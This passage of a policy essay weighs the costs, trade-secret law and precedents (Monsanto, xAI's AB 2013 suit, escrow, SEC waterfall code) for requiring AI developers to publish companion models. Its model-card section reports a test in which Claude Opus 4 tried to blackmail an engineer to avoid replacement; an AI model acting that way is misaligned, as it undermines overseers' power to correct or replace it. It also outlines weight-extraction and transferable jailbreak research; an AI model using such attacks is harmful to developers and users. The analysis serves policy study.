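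In that time, the engineer would have to do the security check and produce all the documentation the proposal requires, including a compliance report. A rule with a fidelity standard would also require tests comparing the two models, and perhaps an inspector during training. A regulator would need to estimate the cost of these tasks before adopting a rule, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission did when it considered requiring some issuers to file runnable programs.

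Updates multiply labour costs more than compute costs. A developer that trains one new base model a year and revises it four times could train the analog from scratch once and distil it again after each revision. If each of the five releases took ten people a month, the staff would cost about $2.1 million a year, nearly as much as training the smallest analog of a model like Grok 4.

Reading the companion costs money too. At about a day per circuit, the rate Gao and colleagues managed on simple-looking examples, one person would need four and a half years of working days to get through 1,000 behaviours. For each task, a computer also first had to make 256 attempts at pruning the model. Language models can now do some of the reading, as they did in describing individual weights. An auditor given access to the deployed model instead would also need time to interpret it, so comparing the two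 arrangements should count only the difference.

### Why developers might publish too few

Upadhyay and colleagues argue that analogs are public goods, meaning that many people can use them at once without using them up, and it is hard to exclude anyone. They draw on Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1962 that companies invest too little in inventions because others can copy them. A developer that publishes an analog pays the whole cost, while researchers, customers and competitors share the benefit.

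A developer will voluntarily publish a companion only if it is worth more to the developer than it costs. Society gains whenever the companion's total value, to the developer and everyone else, exceeds that cost. Suppose a companion costs $10 million, saves its developer $3 million in safety research and is worth $20 million to others. The developer won't publish it, although doing so would leave everyone together $13 million better off. For a developer with faults to hide, the companion's value could even be negative.

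This argument is sound if B is large, but nobody has measured B. B should also exclude whatever researchers can already do with models that anyone can download. Google and OpenAI already publish small open models without any requirement, but the market lacks models that a developer ties to a particular deployed system. The extra value of that tie depends on fidelity. If findings from an analog carry over no better than findings from Gemma, a requirement would cost millions of dollars for very little gain.

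The public-goods argument also applies only to companions that anyone can use. A companion deposited only with a few auditors has to be justified by the value of their audits. A shortage of public goods is as much a reason to subsidize them as to require them by law.

### Who should pay

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay. It creates the risk, profits from the deployed model and controls how efficiently it makes the companion. But a developer that pays has a reason to choose the cheapest companion the law allows. Under the analog proposal, a model with 0.5% of the original's parameters would satisfy the law for a tenth of the cost of one with 5%, even if outsiders learned much less from it. The law would need a fidelity standard to rule out such weak companions.

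Customers would probably pay part of the cost through higher prices. This is reasonable in so far as they benefit from safer models, and a large developer's customers would barely notice the increase. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but returned to an operating loss. If it spent $25 million on a companion every quarter, passing on that cost would raise its prices by about 0.15%. A smaller developer with the same fixed costs would find it harder to pass them on if it had a larger competitor.

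Charging auditors for the companion would put its cost on the people who use it and might discourage frivolous requests. But each additional copy costs almost nothing. The $1,813 in the published estimate covers about 1,250 downloads of a 16-gigabyte file, or $1.45 each. A fee large enough to recover millions of dollars would mainly exclude universities and nonprofits, whose findings also help people who didn't pay for them.

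The state could pay for companion models, since the public would benefit from them. But if it simply reimbursed developers, taxpayers would be covering the compliance costs of some very rich companies, which would have little reason to keep those costs down. Public money is easier to justify for checking and reading the companion, because auditors paid by the developer have a reason to please it. A levy on developers could also fund this work, as long as a public body chose the auditors. If developers paid for the companion and its examination were funded separately, each cost would fall on the party best able to control it.

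### Small developers and thresholds

A smaller model's analog needs less compute, so compute by itself doesn't put small developers at much of a disadvantage, but fixed labour costs do. The $2.1 million a year in the earlier example is 0.04% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. For the Chinese developer MiniMax, which spent $141 million on research compute over a recent twelve-month period, it would be 1.5%, a share about 35 times as large.

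Upadhyay and colleagues expect analogs to help competition, because startups and universities would get useful models free. Large developers subject to the rule could supply models to small ones that are exempt, but exempting small developers requires a threshold. The existing frameworks that the proposal relies on typically use compute, model size or how widely a model is deployed.

One possible threshold is 10²⁶ operations of training compute. With Denain and Wu's range of chip prices and efficiencies, a run of that size costs roughly $120 million to $560 million. This threshold would exempt MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Z.ai. Each developer's final training runs over about a year cost only around $30 million in total. But compute gets cheaper as chips improve, so a fixed threshold covers more developers every year. Epoch AI dates the first model above the threshold to February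 2025, and projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

A regulator could raise the threshold regularly, or base it on revenue to reflect developers' ability to pay. It could also exempt any developer that publishes the weights of its deployed model, since outsiders would not need a companion. None of these rules would ensure that every capable model had a companion. As Denain and Wu point out, a company can learn from the leaders' models and reproduce their results for much less money, so a powerful model could fall below a threshold based on training cost.

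## Trade secrets and what a companion gives away

A companion's biggest drawback for its developer may be what competitors learn from it. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Both elements appear in California and federal law, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains. Unlike a patent, a trade secret has no fixed term, but its protection ends once the information is no longer secret. Under the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), owners lose their property right if they tell people who have no duty to keep the secret. Competitors may also work out a secret lawfully, for example by taking apart a product they have bought.

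Publishing a companion under an open licence would end trade secret protection for whatever competitors could learn by studying it, but sharing it with auditors who had agreed to confidentiality would not end that protection.

### What the weights reveal

The architecture is the easiest thing to learn from a companion, whose files show the number of layers, the width of the hidden state and the type of attention. Under the analog proposal, the original must have the same design or a closely matched one. The size cap leaves the original's size uncertain by a factor of ten, but competitors might be able to narrow that range.

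Carlini and colleagues showed one way in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Their method relies on the stored token vectors that a model compares with its last hidden state, h. If those vectors are the rows of a matrix W, the scores for all the tokens are

scores = W·h

W has d columns, where d is the width of the hidden state, so every list of scores is a combination of the same d columns. Someone who collects more than d lists can find d by counting how many of them are independent. The researchers recovered W, up to a change of coordinates, from two older OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the method harder to use.

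A dense transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, so if two models have the same proportions, the ratio of their sizes is the cube of the ratio of their widths. Suppose a companion has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives about 6.4 billion parameters. If a competitor found that the original was four times as wide, at 16,384, they would estimate that it had 4³ = 64 times as many parameters, or about 410 billion. The estimate would be wrong if the original had different proportions or used only some of its parameters for each token. But a fidelity rule that made developers supply log-probabilities would also give outsiders some of the output they need to find the original's width.

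A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, partly reveals the mixture of a model's training data. Developers usually build one by repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text. The order of the merges reflects which languages and kinds of text were in the sample. In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Hayase and colleagues used this order to estimate that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English. However, a tokenizer's sample can differ from the model's training data, and many developers already publish their tokenizers.

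Weights can reveal more, because models memorize some passages of their training text and outsiders can sometimes get a model to repeat them. Larger models memorize more, so a companion would probably give away less than the original.

The training recipe is harder to recover, because weights do not record which documents the developer rejected or which experiments failed. Competitors would learn more from the training or distillation scripts that the proposal requires developers to publish. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) gives the example of a new dataset-filtering rule that produces some capability more efficiently than known methods. A developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule, but a complete script would contain it. If the law let developers withhold their filtering code, auditors would find it harder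 to tell whether a developer had filtered out embarrassing examples before making the companion.

Explanations can give away a model too, as Milli and colleagues showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019). Take a simple model with n inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Someone who sees only the answers of a linear model with n inputs needs n + 1 of them to work out its n weights and its constant term b. If the provider also explains how strongly each input affects the answer, it has disclosed the weights, and one answer is enough to find b. Large networks are harder to reconstruct this way because the effect of each input changes from one request to the next. Publishing transcoders trained on the deployed model would still reveal its width and the directions of many of its features. Publishing a scaled-down copy with its own transcoders instead would reveal only the copy's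 width and feature directions.

### Copying by distillation

Competitors can also copy what a model does without learning how its developer made it, and they already try to do so through APIs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. The same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. Both companies have a commercial interest in the matter, and outsiders can check little of their evidence.

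Trade-secret law is an awkward remedy for this kind of copying because the developer sells the answers to customers and so does not keep them secret. The developer can rely more directly on its terms of service, which typically forbid customers to train competing models, and it can close suspicious accounts.

Neither defence would work for a published companion. A competitor could run it without an account, record its full probabilities and, under a licence such as Apache 2.0, build a commercial product on it. But the competitor would be copying a much weaker model than the one behind the API. Distilling the companion probably wouldn't reproduce abilities that only the original has.

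The developer's commercial loss depends mostly on how much better the companion is than the free models of similar size that competitors could use instead. If it is no better than Gemma, competitors gain little. A companion distilled from a frontier model might be considerably better, and would then compete with the small, cheap models that many developers sell alongside their largest ones. The size cap protects the developer's best product from this competition, but not its smaller models.

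### Attacks that carry over

Developers also object on security grounds. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues found that prompts designed to defeat the safeguards of small open models also worked on some closed commercial models. Success rates varied greatly between models and were higher for OpenAI's, possibly because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. A distilled companion would likewise be trained on the answers of its original.

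Other attacks transfer poorly between models. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that images designed to make one vision-language model misbehave rarely worked on another unless the two were very similar. A companion is meant to be similar to the deployed model, so attacks developed on it may still transfer.

Even unreliable transfer can help an attacker. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds without a companion, an attacker needs 10,000 attempts on average, which gives the developer many chances to notice. If testing on a companion first raises the success rate to one in 20, the attacker needs only about 20 attempts on the deployed model. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

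Attackers can already practise on other open models, so the companion adds only the risk beyond that. Defenders can practise on the companion too, and may find weaknesses before attackers do. The delay and security check in the analog proposal might catch some weaknesses before publication. Weaknesses found later are a problem because nobody can recall published weights. The developer can either fix the deployed model, which makes the companion match it less closely, or leave the weakness in place.

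A strict security check would also conflict with a fidelity standard. The developer could pass the check most easily by making the companion fail differently from the deployed model, but auditors want it to fail in the same ways. A public companion that helps auditors find weaknesses in the deployed model will also help attackers find them. A confidential deposit would limit who could examine the companion.

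### *Monsanto* and compelled disclosure

In the United States, a developer forced to publish its secrets could invoke the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The leading case is *Monsanto*. Companies had to submit safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a pesticide, and Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data. The law let the EPA disclose much of this data and use it when judging competitors' applications.

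The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats them as property. To decide whether the government has taken property, courts weigh the character of the government's action, its economic impact and its interference with "reasonable investment-backed expectations". The Court decided the case on the last factor, and the result depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

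| Date of submission | What the law promised at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about safety data | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked, and the EPA accepted, as trade secrets | A taking if the EPA broke the promise and Monsanto was not adequately compensated |
| After 30 September 1978 | Limited periods of exclusive use and compensation, but possible disclosure of safety data at any time | No taking |

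A company that submits data knowing that the government may publish it cannot reasonably expect secrecy. The Court reasoned that Monsanto, which kept submitting data after 1978, had accepted disclosure in exchange for the right to sell pesticides. The conditions on that right only had to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest. But where the government had promised confidentiality, it didn't matter that Monsanto could still use the data after disclosure, because the secret's value came from keeping competitors from using it.

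Even if the disclosure had been a taking, that would not necessarily have stopped it. The Court overturned an order that had blocked the EPA, because Monsanto could sue the government for compensation afterwards.

This reasoning seems to let a government defeat any claim by announcing its intentions in advance, but later cases suggest some limits. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredients, which it could publish. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that raisin growers had not given up their rights by choosing to sell raisins. It distinguished selling ordinary produce from receiving a permit to sell dangerous pesticides. A developer would argue that offering a chatbot is more like selling raisins, while a government would argue that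 frontier models are more like dangerous pesticides.

The Ninth Circuit's more recent decision in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) was more favourable to disclosure. Oregon requires drug companies to report information about certain price increases, and the state may publish trade secrets from those reports if the public interest requires it. The industry association, PhRMA, argued that any such publication would be an unconstitutional taking. The court rejected the claim under all three factors. PhRMA had challenged the law as a whole, before Oregon had published any claimed secret, and Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* attributes its defeat largely to that choice. A company that objected to the publication of a particular secret might do better. PhRMA (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to consider whether companies in highly regulated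 industries categorically lack protected expectations in their trade secrets.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The first major test of these arguments for AI concerns California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the beginning of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the summary's 12 topics, which include the datasets' sources and approximate size, whether they contain personal information, and whether the developer cleaned them.

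Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and was unconstitutionally vague. The next day, xAI published a limited summary that, by its own account, revealed no secrets. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continued.

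xAI's takings claim failed at this stage because it was too general. Judge Bernal accepted that datasets, and details about them, could hypothetically be trade secrets. But xAI had mostly described how AI companies generally compete over data. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way (PPC Land). The judge called the complaint "generalized, abstract pleading" (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The company can still try to prove its claim with more specific evidence.

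OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their training data summaries. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that if California accepts those summaries as sufficient, xAI will have to explain why complying would force it to give up trade secrets when its competitors complied without difficulty. The law also applies to older models, which helps xAI's case because it built some of them before it could have known about the requirement.

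The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts apply one of three tests to a law that makes a company publish information:

- Strict scrutiny requires a compelling government interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive.
- Intermediate scrutiny, from a case called *Central Hudson*, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
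- The most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures. They must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare AI products. He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than *Zauderer*, which was originally meant to correct misleading advertising. He thought it was too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

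xAI appealed and is asking for strict scrutiny, while California defends the summaries as factual information about a product. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The law remains in force in the meantime. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten most other AI disclosure laws too.

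### From a summary to a working model

A companion requirement would test that limit much harder than AB 2013 does. Loring (2026) points out in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose weights, architecture or complete datasets. In a brief supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and other groups defend the law as the equivalent of an ingredient label. A companion is closer to a small working version of the product than to a label.

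xAI had trouble showing that a summary would expose any particular secret. A developer required to publish a companion would therefore find this much easier, because it could point to a specific feature of its architecture and the line in the companion's files that reveals it. Hattingh notes that courts accept specific details, such as a recipe, as trade secrets more readily than general descriptions.

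Redaction would do little to protect trade secrets in a companion model. California's SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, lets them remove trade secrets from what they publish. That works for documents, but a developer can't find which of a companion's billion weights contain a secret and delete only those. It would have to build the companion differently to keep the secret out, which could make it less faithful to the deployed model.

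The government's best answer is that developers had notice. If a law applied only to models that developers began training after it passed, they would know the conditions before investing, as Monsanto did after 1978. The analog proposal would make compliance voluntary for the first year. The developer of a model already in training might still have a claim if the rule covered that model on the first day of the second year.

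*Monsanto* is a weaker precedent for publishing the product itself. The 1978 pesticide law allowed the disclosure of safety data, but it generally kept manufacturing processes secret unless the EPA found disclosure necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. It also barred the EPA from giving data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent. A companion published under an open licence would mix safety evidence with information about manufacture, and competitors could download both.

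Having to create the companion is less of a legal obstacle than it may seem. Pesticide companies also have to pay for tests they might not otherwise run, and courts generally treat such expenses as an ordinary cost of regulation. But unlike those tests, a companion is useful to competitors as a product. A developer could argue that forcing it to make a companion and license it to everyone is an outright appropriation of property, which is harder for a government to justify than a regulation that reduces the property's value. xAI made a similar argument about its data. Hattingh knows of no case in which this argument has succeeded for trade secrets, but it would be stronger for a working model than for a summary.

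On compelled speech, Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts about a product rather than judgments on contested issues. Requiring a fidelity score could fit that advice. The companion itself is harder to classify because it is a program that can produce text on any subject, including controversial ones. A government might argue that it is regulating a product, not speech.

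If a court applied intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to show that publication was no more extensive than necessary. Developers would reply that auditors could study the deployed model, or a companion, in confidence. The government would then need evidence that public release finds faults that auditors miss. Many independent researchers would plausibly find more faults than a few auditors would, but this supports publication only if their findings about the companion also hold for the deployed model.

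### The European ruling on explanations and secrecy

A similar conflict arose in a European legal case about a credit check. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked how the assessment worked. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but Dun & Bradstreet resisted giving more details, citing trade secrecy.

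In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula would not be enough. The company might meet this requirement by telling her how different personal data would have changed the result.

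The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access to information when disclosure would endanger a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person requesting access may see.

The ruling covers automated decisions about individuals, not the general safety of chatbots, and it does not require anyone to publish a model. A companion might not satisfy it, because published weights would explain nothing to most customers, and an explanation taken from a companion would describe the procedure actually used only if the companion was faithful in that respect. The ruling shows that a European company can't end an inquiry just by claiming a trade secret. But the company first discloses the secret to an authority that can keep it confidential,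 which favours depositing a companion over publishing it.

### Incentive and shield

The economic case for secrecy rests on Arrow's argument that companies underinvest in what others can copy. The trial court in *Monsanto* found that a potential pesticide typically cost $5 million to $15 million a year for several years, and that development took 14 to 22 years. It concluded that using Monsanto's data for competitors' applications gave the competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense". AI developers spend far more, though over shorter periods. A developer that expected new techniques to stop being secret within three months of deployment might invest less in finding them, or avoid using them in any model that required a companion.

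Secrecy can also protect companies from scrutiny. By May 2020, drug companies had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon, or more than four per report. PhRMA's figure for December 2023 was more than 10,500. Some of these claims may be justified, but the companies had an incentive to make one whenever they were in doubt. The same problem seems to exist in finance, where the US commodity regulator retreated from a plan to obtain traders' source code.

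xAI also argued that the public would have little use for details about training data. Hattingh replies that some risks become apparent only after disclosure, as when scientists discover that a listed ingredient is toxic. The same is true of a companion, since researchers may find uses for it that neither the developer nor the regulator expected. But Hattingh also accepts that disclosure to regulators might serve part of the public interest without informing competitors.

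The 1978 pesticide law was meant to satisfy both sides. It gave companies ten years of exclusive use of data on new active ingredients, and required competitors to offer compensation for using certain other data within 15 years of its submission. A ten-year period would be useless for a companion, because the deployed model would be retired long before it ended. A licence that allowed safety research but temporarily barred commercial use might work better, although it would be hard to enforce against a competitor that secretly trained on the companion's outputs.

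A government would do better to announce its terms early, whatever they are. AI developers do not have long-established legal expectations about what they may keep secret, and Hattingh sees this as an opportunity to set reasonable ones. If a government promised confidentiality now and withdrew the promise later, as Congress did with pesticide data, it might have to compensate developers for the secrets it had promised to protect.

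## Model cards, source-code escrow and regulatory filings

A companion requirement would be new, but governments and companies have long sought ways to let outsiders examine products that their makers want to keep secret. Four arrangements resemble a companion requirement in some respect. The closest is a plan by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make sellers of certain bonds file a working computer program that applies each bond's payment rules.

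| Arrangement | What the maker hands over | Who receives it | Who checks that it matches the product | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A description with test results | Everyone | Usually only the developer | Common, but uneven |
| Source-code escrow | The original source code | An agent, and the customer if a set condition occurs | The agent, if someone pays for a check | Routine in commercial software |
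| Regulation AT | A trading firm's original source code | The regulator | The regulator | Withdrawn in 2020 |
| SEC payment program | A second, runnable version of the payment rules | Everyone | Investors, by comparing it with the contract | Proposed in 2010, never adopted |

### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that developers publish a model card with every trained model. The card is a page or two long and includes the model's limits and separate test results for different groups of people. One of the paper's examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its card gave separate error rates for younger and older men and women, which revealed that the program often mistook unsmiling older men for smiling ones, a problem that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

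Developers of large language models now publish much longer documents, often called system cards because they also cover the filters and other software around the model. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 ran to 120 pages. It reported that in a fictional test scenario, Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to stop the company from replacing it. Readers can therefore learn of a serious fault from a document alone. But Anthropic chose the scenarios, and readers have no way to examine what happened inside the model during the test.

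Many model cards leave out the parts an auditor would want most. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Roughly three-quarters had something under training, but fewer than one in five had anything under limitations or evaluation. Many of those cards come from small developers and hobbyists, but large companies leave gaps too. In 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that the model was not a frontier model.

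The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by university researchers, scores leading developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, data and business practices. The average was 58 in 2024 and 40 in December 2025. The researchers revised their questions in between, so the two averages are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign that disclosure was improving.

Outsiders seldom check a whole card against the model. Some cards include results from independent evaluators, but the developer decides what access those evaluators get. A card's advantage over a companion is that its test results come from the deployed model or an earlier version of it. The analog proposal includes both a companion and a card, and the card would be the natural place to report a fidelity score.

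### Source-code escrow

A business that buys software usually receives only the compiled program, which a computer can run but a programmer can hardly read or repair. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the business may be unable to fix the software it depends on. Under an escrow agreement, the supplier deposits the source code with an independent agent, who releases it to the business only if a condition in the contract is met, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or failure to maintain the software.

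The deposit might be incomplete or out of date, so escrow agents sell several levels of checking. The most basic check confirms that the files are present and readable. In a more thorough one, engineers build the program on a clean computer, using only the deposited files and instructions, and compare the result with the program the customer uses. A match shows that the deposit is the program's actual source code, not an imitation whose fidelity would have to be measured.

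North Carolina applied the idea to voting machines after an electronic system in Carteret County lost 4,438 votes in the November 2004 election. A 2005 state law required suppliers to deposit all software relevant to their voting systems, including source code, and to report any change. It also required each supplier's chief executive to swear that the deposited code was the code running in the state's machines, and made a wilful breach a felony.

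Diebold, then a leading supplier, went to court to avoid the requirement, arguing that it could not deposit components that belonged to other companies, such as Microsoft's Windows. The court gave it no exemption, and Diebold left the state's market in December 2005. The episode suggests that a deposit rule can have real force, but also that a supplier may leave a small market rather than comply. North Carolina addressed the matching problem by requiring a personal oath backed by criminal penalties, which is stricter than anything in the analog proposal.

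Deposited source code reveals faults only when someone reads it. In 2007, California asked university researchers to examine the source code of voting systems from three suppliers, and they found serious security flaws in all three. The secretary of state withdrew approval of the systems and then restored it with conditions.

An AI developer could deposit the weights of its deployed model in the same way. The escrow agent could load them, run some recorded requests and compare the outputs with the answers customers received. But weights are more like a compiled program than source code, because people cannot read them. Researchers in California could read instructions that programmers had written for other programmers. An auditor given deposited weights would have the right model but would still have to do all the work of interpreting it.

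### Regulation AT

Companies can object even when only a regulator would see their code. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, faced this objection to Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). The rules were meant to reduce the risk that trading algorithms would disrupt electronic markets, for example by mistakenly flooding an exchange with orders.

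The version the CFTC proposed in December 2015 would have required certain firms that traded by algorithm to register, preserve their source code and produce it on request, without a subpoena. The lack of a subpoena mattered because a company can ask a court to narrow or cancel one before handing anything over. Firms also regarded their code as their most valuable secret and doubted that a government agency could protect it from hackers.

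The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) summarizes the resistance. The CFTC received 54 comment letters on the original plan, and 19 more after a public meeting in June 2016, all of which expressed concern. In November 2016, it issued a revised version that would have required the commissioners themselves to approve a request for code. The revision drew another 27 letters. Critics objected to the source-code rule, the registration requirement, the detailed list of risk controls and the cost.

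According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2020), the commissioners approved the withdrawal by three votes to two on 25 June 2020. Chairman Heath Tarbert and Commissioners Quintenz and Stump voted in favour, and Commissioners Behnam and Berkovitz voted against. The commission also rejected the policy behind the text and decided not to pursue any rule that would make firms disclose source code without a subpoena. Tarbert called the source-code requirement the most problematic part of the plan.

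Tarbert also argued that the required risk controls would have stayed as they were in 2015, although futures trading volumes had since grown by more than half. The CFTC instead proposed three broad principles that would require exchanges to adopt rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions; to apply risk controls to all electronic orders; and to notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. Tarbert reasoned that exchanges understand these risks better than the regulator does and have their own reasons to keep markets working.

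That reasoning fits AI developers less well, because an exchange supervises other companies' trading, while a developer would be supervising its own model. The worry about frozen rules still applies to a law that names one interpretability method.

The experience with Regulation AT suggests that confidentiality might not remove opposition to a companion model. But the proposal covered the original code, and a companion would reveal less. The CFTC also kept its power to subpoena code from a particular firm, so withdrawing the proposal limited routine access but not investigations.

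### What the SEC wanted issuers to file

The SEC's plan was much closer to a companion model. It concerned asset-backed securities, which are bonds whose payments come from a pool of loans. For example, a lender can sell thousands of mortgages to an entity created to buy them, which pays for them by selling bonds to investors. The borrowers' monthly payments then go to the bondholders.

The bonds come in classes with different rights to that money. The contract contains rules for dividing each month's receipts among the classes, known as the waterfall. Cheng (2015), in *Meeting with Representatives of Intex Solutions, Inc*, attached an example to a record of talks between SEC staff and a software vendor. One clause paid principal to Class A, then M-1, M-2, B-1 and B-2, in that order, until each had received all it was owed. In Python, the same rule is a series of lines like these, where P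 is the principal available that month:

paid to A = min(P, amount owed to A)

paid to M-1 = min(P − paid to A, amount owed to M-1)

Other contracts divide principal in proportion to what each class is owed, and some switch between the two methods when defaults reach a certain level. The table compares the two methods for a hypothetical month with $10 million to divide.

| Class | Owed ($ million) | Paid in order ($ million) | Paid in proportion ($ million) |
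|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| M-1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| M-2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B-1 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| B-2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

To value one class, an investor has to estimate the payments that class will receive over many years. A common method is to generate many random scenarios for interest rates, early repayments, defaults and losses, calculate the pool's receipts in each, and pass those receipts through the waterfall. The investor needs the waterfall as a computer program to do this, but the law only required issuers to describe it in the prospectus, the document offering the bonds for sale.

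According to the SEC (2010), investors had to translate the legal text into code themselves, often without enough time to finish before deciding whether to buy. Small investors might lack the expertise, and anyone could make a mistake. Many investors therefore relied on credit rating agencies, whose ratings had failed badly in the financial crisis. The company selling the bonds, or the bank that marketed them, generally had a computer model of the waterfall but no duty to share it.

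The SEC therefore proposed that most issuers file the waterfall as Python source code with the prospectus. Anyone could download the program from the SEC's website and run it. It would have to accept the user's own assumptions about interest rates, defaults, early repayments and losses, and read the standard files of individual loan data that the SEC also planned to require. It would then calculate the amount and timing of every payment to every class until the bonds' final maturity. Investors could run the program again as new loan data arrived. If the payment rules of a credit card trust changed, its issuer would have to file a new version.

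Python suited the purpose partly for security reasons. The SEC did not accept executable files, which could carry malicious code, but Python programs remain readable text until the user's computer runs them. The SEC did not plan to test the code before issuers filed it, and it asked commenters whether downloading it would endanger investors.

Each issuer would also supply sample inputs and the outputs they should produce, which would let investors confirm that the program worked on their computers. If the programmer had misread a clause of the contract, the sample outputs would contain the same error and the program would still match them, so someone would have to compare the code with the contract to find the mistake. A companion model's developer could likewise publish sample prompts and answers, but these would confirm only that the download had worked.

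### Two hours per deal

The SEC estimated that each company organizing such deals would spend 672 hours, or $159,600, on setup. After that, converting each deal's waterfall to the required format would take two hours and cost $700. A company with ten deals would pay $166,600, or $16,660 per deal. The estimate was this low because the SEC believed companies already had the waterfall in some programming language when they offered the bonds.

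Issuers denied producing such models. Asset Securitization Report's *Bridging Waterfall Gap Between Issuers and Investors Faces Big Hurdles* reports that the American Securitization Forum, a trade body whose members included both issuers and investors, failed to agree on a position. Its issuers questioned whether a viable market would survive the rule. The American Bankers Association called the program "unworkable". JPMorgan Chase objected that the SEC was asking for a predictive model of the loans as well as the payment rules, and that every deal would need its own model.

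Both sides were partly right about whether the programs already existed. For mortgage bonds, the issuer or its bank typically encoded the waterfall with a tool from the software vendor Intex Solutions, or paid Intex to do it. A machine-readable version of the rules existed, but it was in a vendor's format, and converting it to public Python code required further work.

A group of companies that issued bonds backed by car loans suspected that the SEC's two-hour estimate was "not even within an order of magnitude" of the truth. They pointed out that underwriters, lawyers, auditors and programmers would all have to verify each program. The estimate was almost certainly too low, but the cost of programming could hardly have threatened the market. Ten times the estimate would be $7,000 per deal, and a hundred times would be $70,000, or 0.014% of a $500 million deal.

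Liability was a more serious objection. The program would be part of the prospectus, so an issuer could face claims under securities law if the code contained a mistake. Intex said no software developer can always guarantee a model's performance, which is why vendors' contracts limit their liability. As a compromise, JPMorgan proposed that issuers file only the payment rules, without any predictive component, and that the filing not carry the usual liability.

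Large investors wanted the opposite. Vanguard considered the program one of the most important changes in the package. Bob Behal of Vanguard said issuers should be accountable for the program's accuracy but not for specific outcomes. An issuer would not be at fault, for example, if the program divided the money correctly but borrowers defaulted more often than the investor had assumed.

The choice of Python also caused arguments that look dated now. Issuers complained that nobody in their industry used it, while the Risk Management Association, a body of financial risk specialists, praised it as concise and able to run on any computer. Microsoft did not object to Python itself but opposed requiring any single language.

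### Bubb's critique

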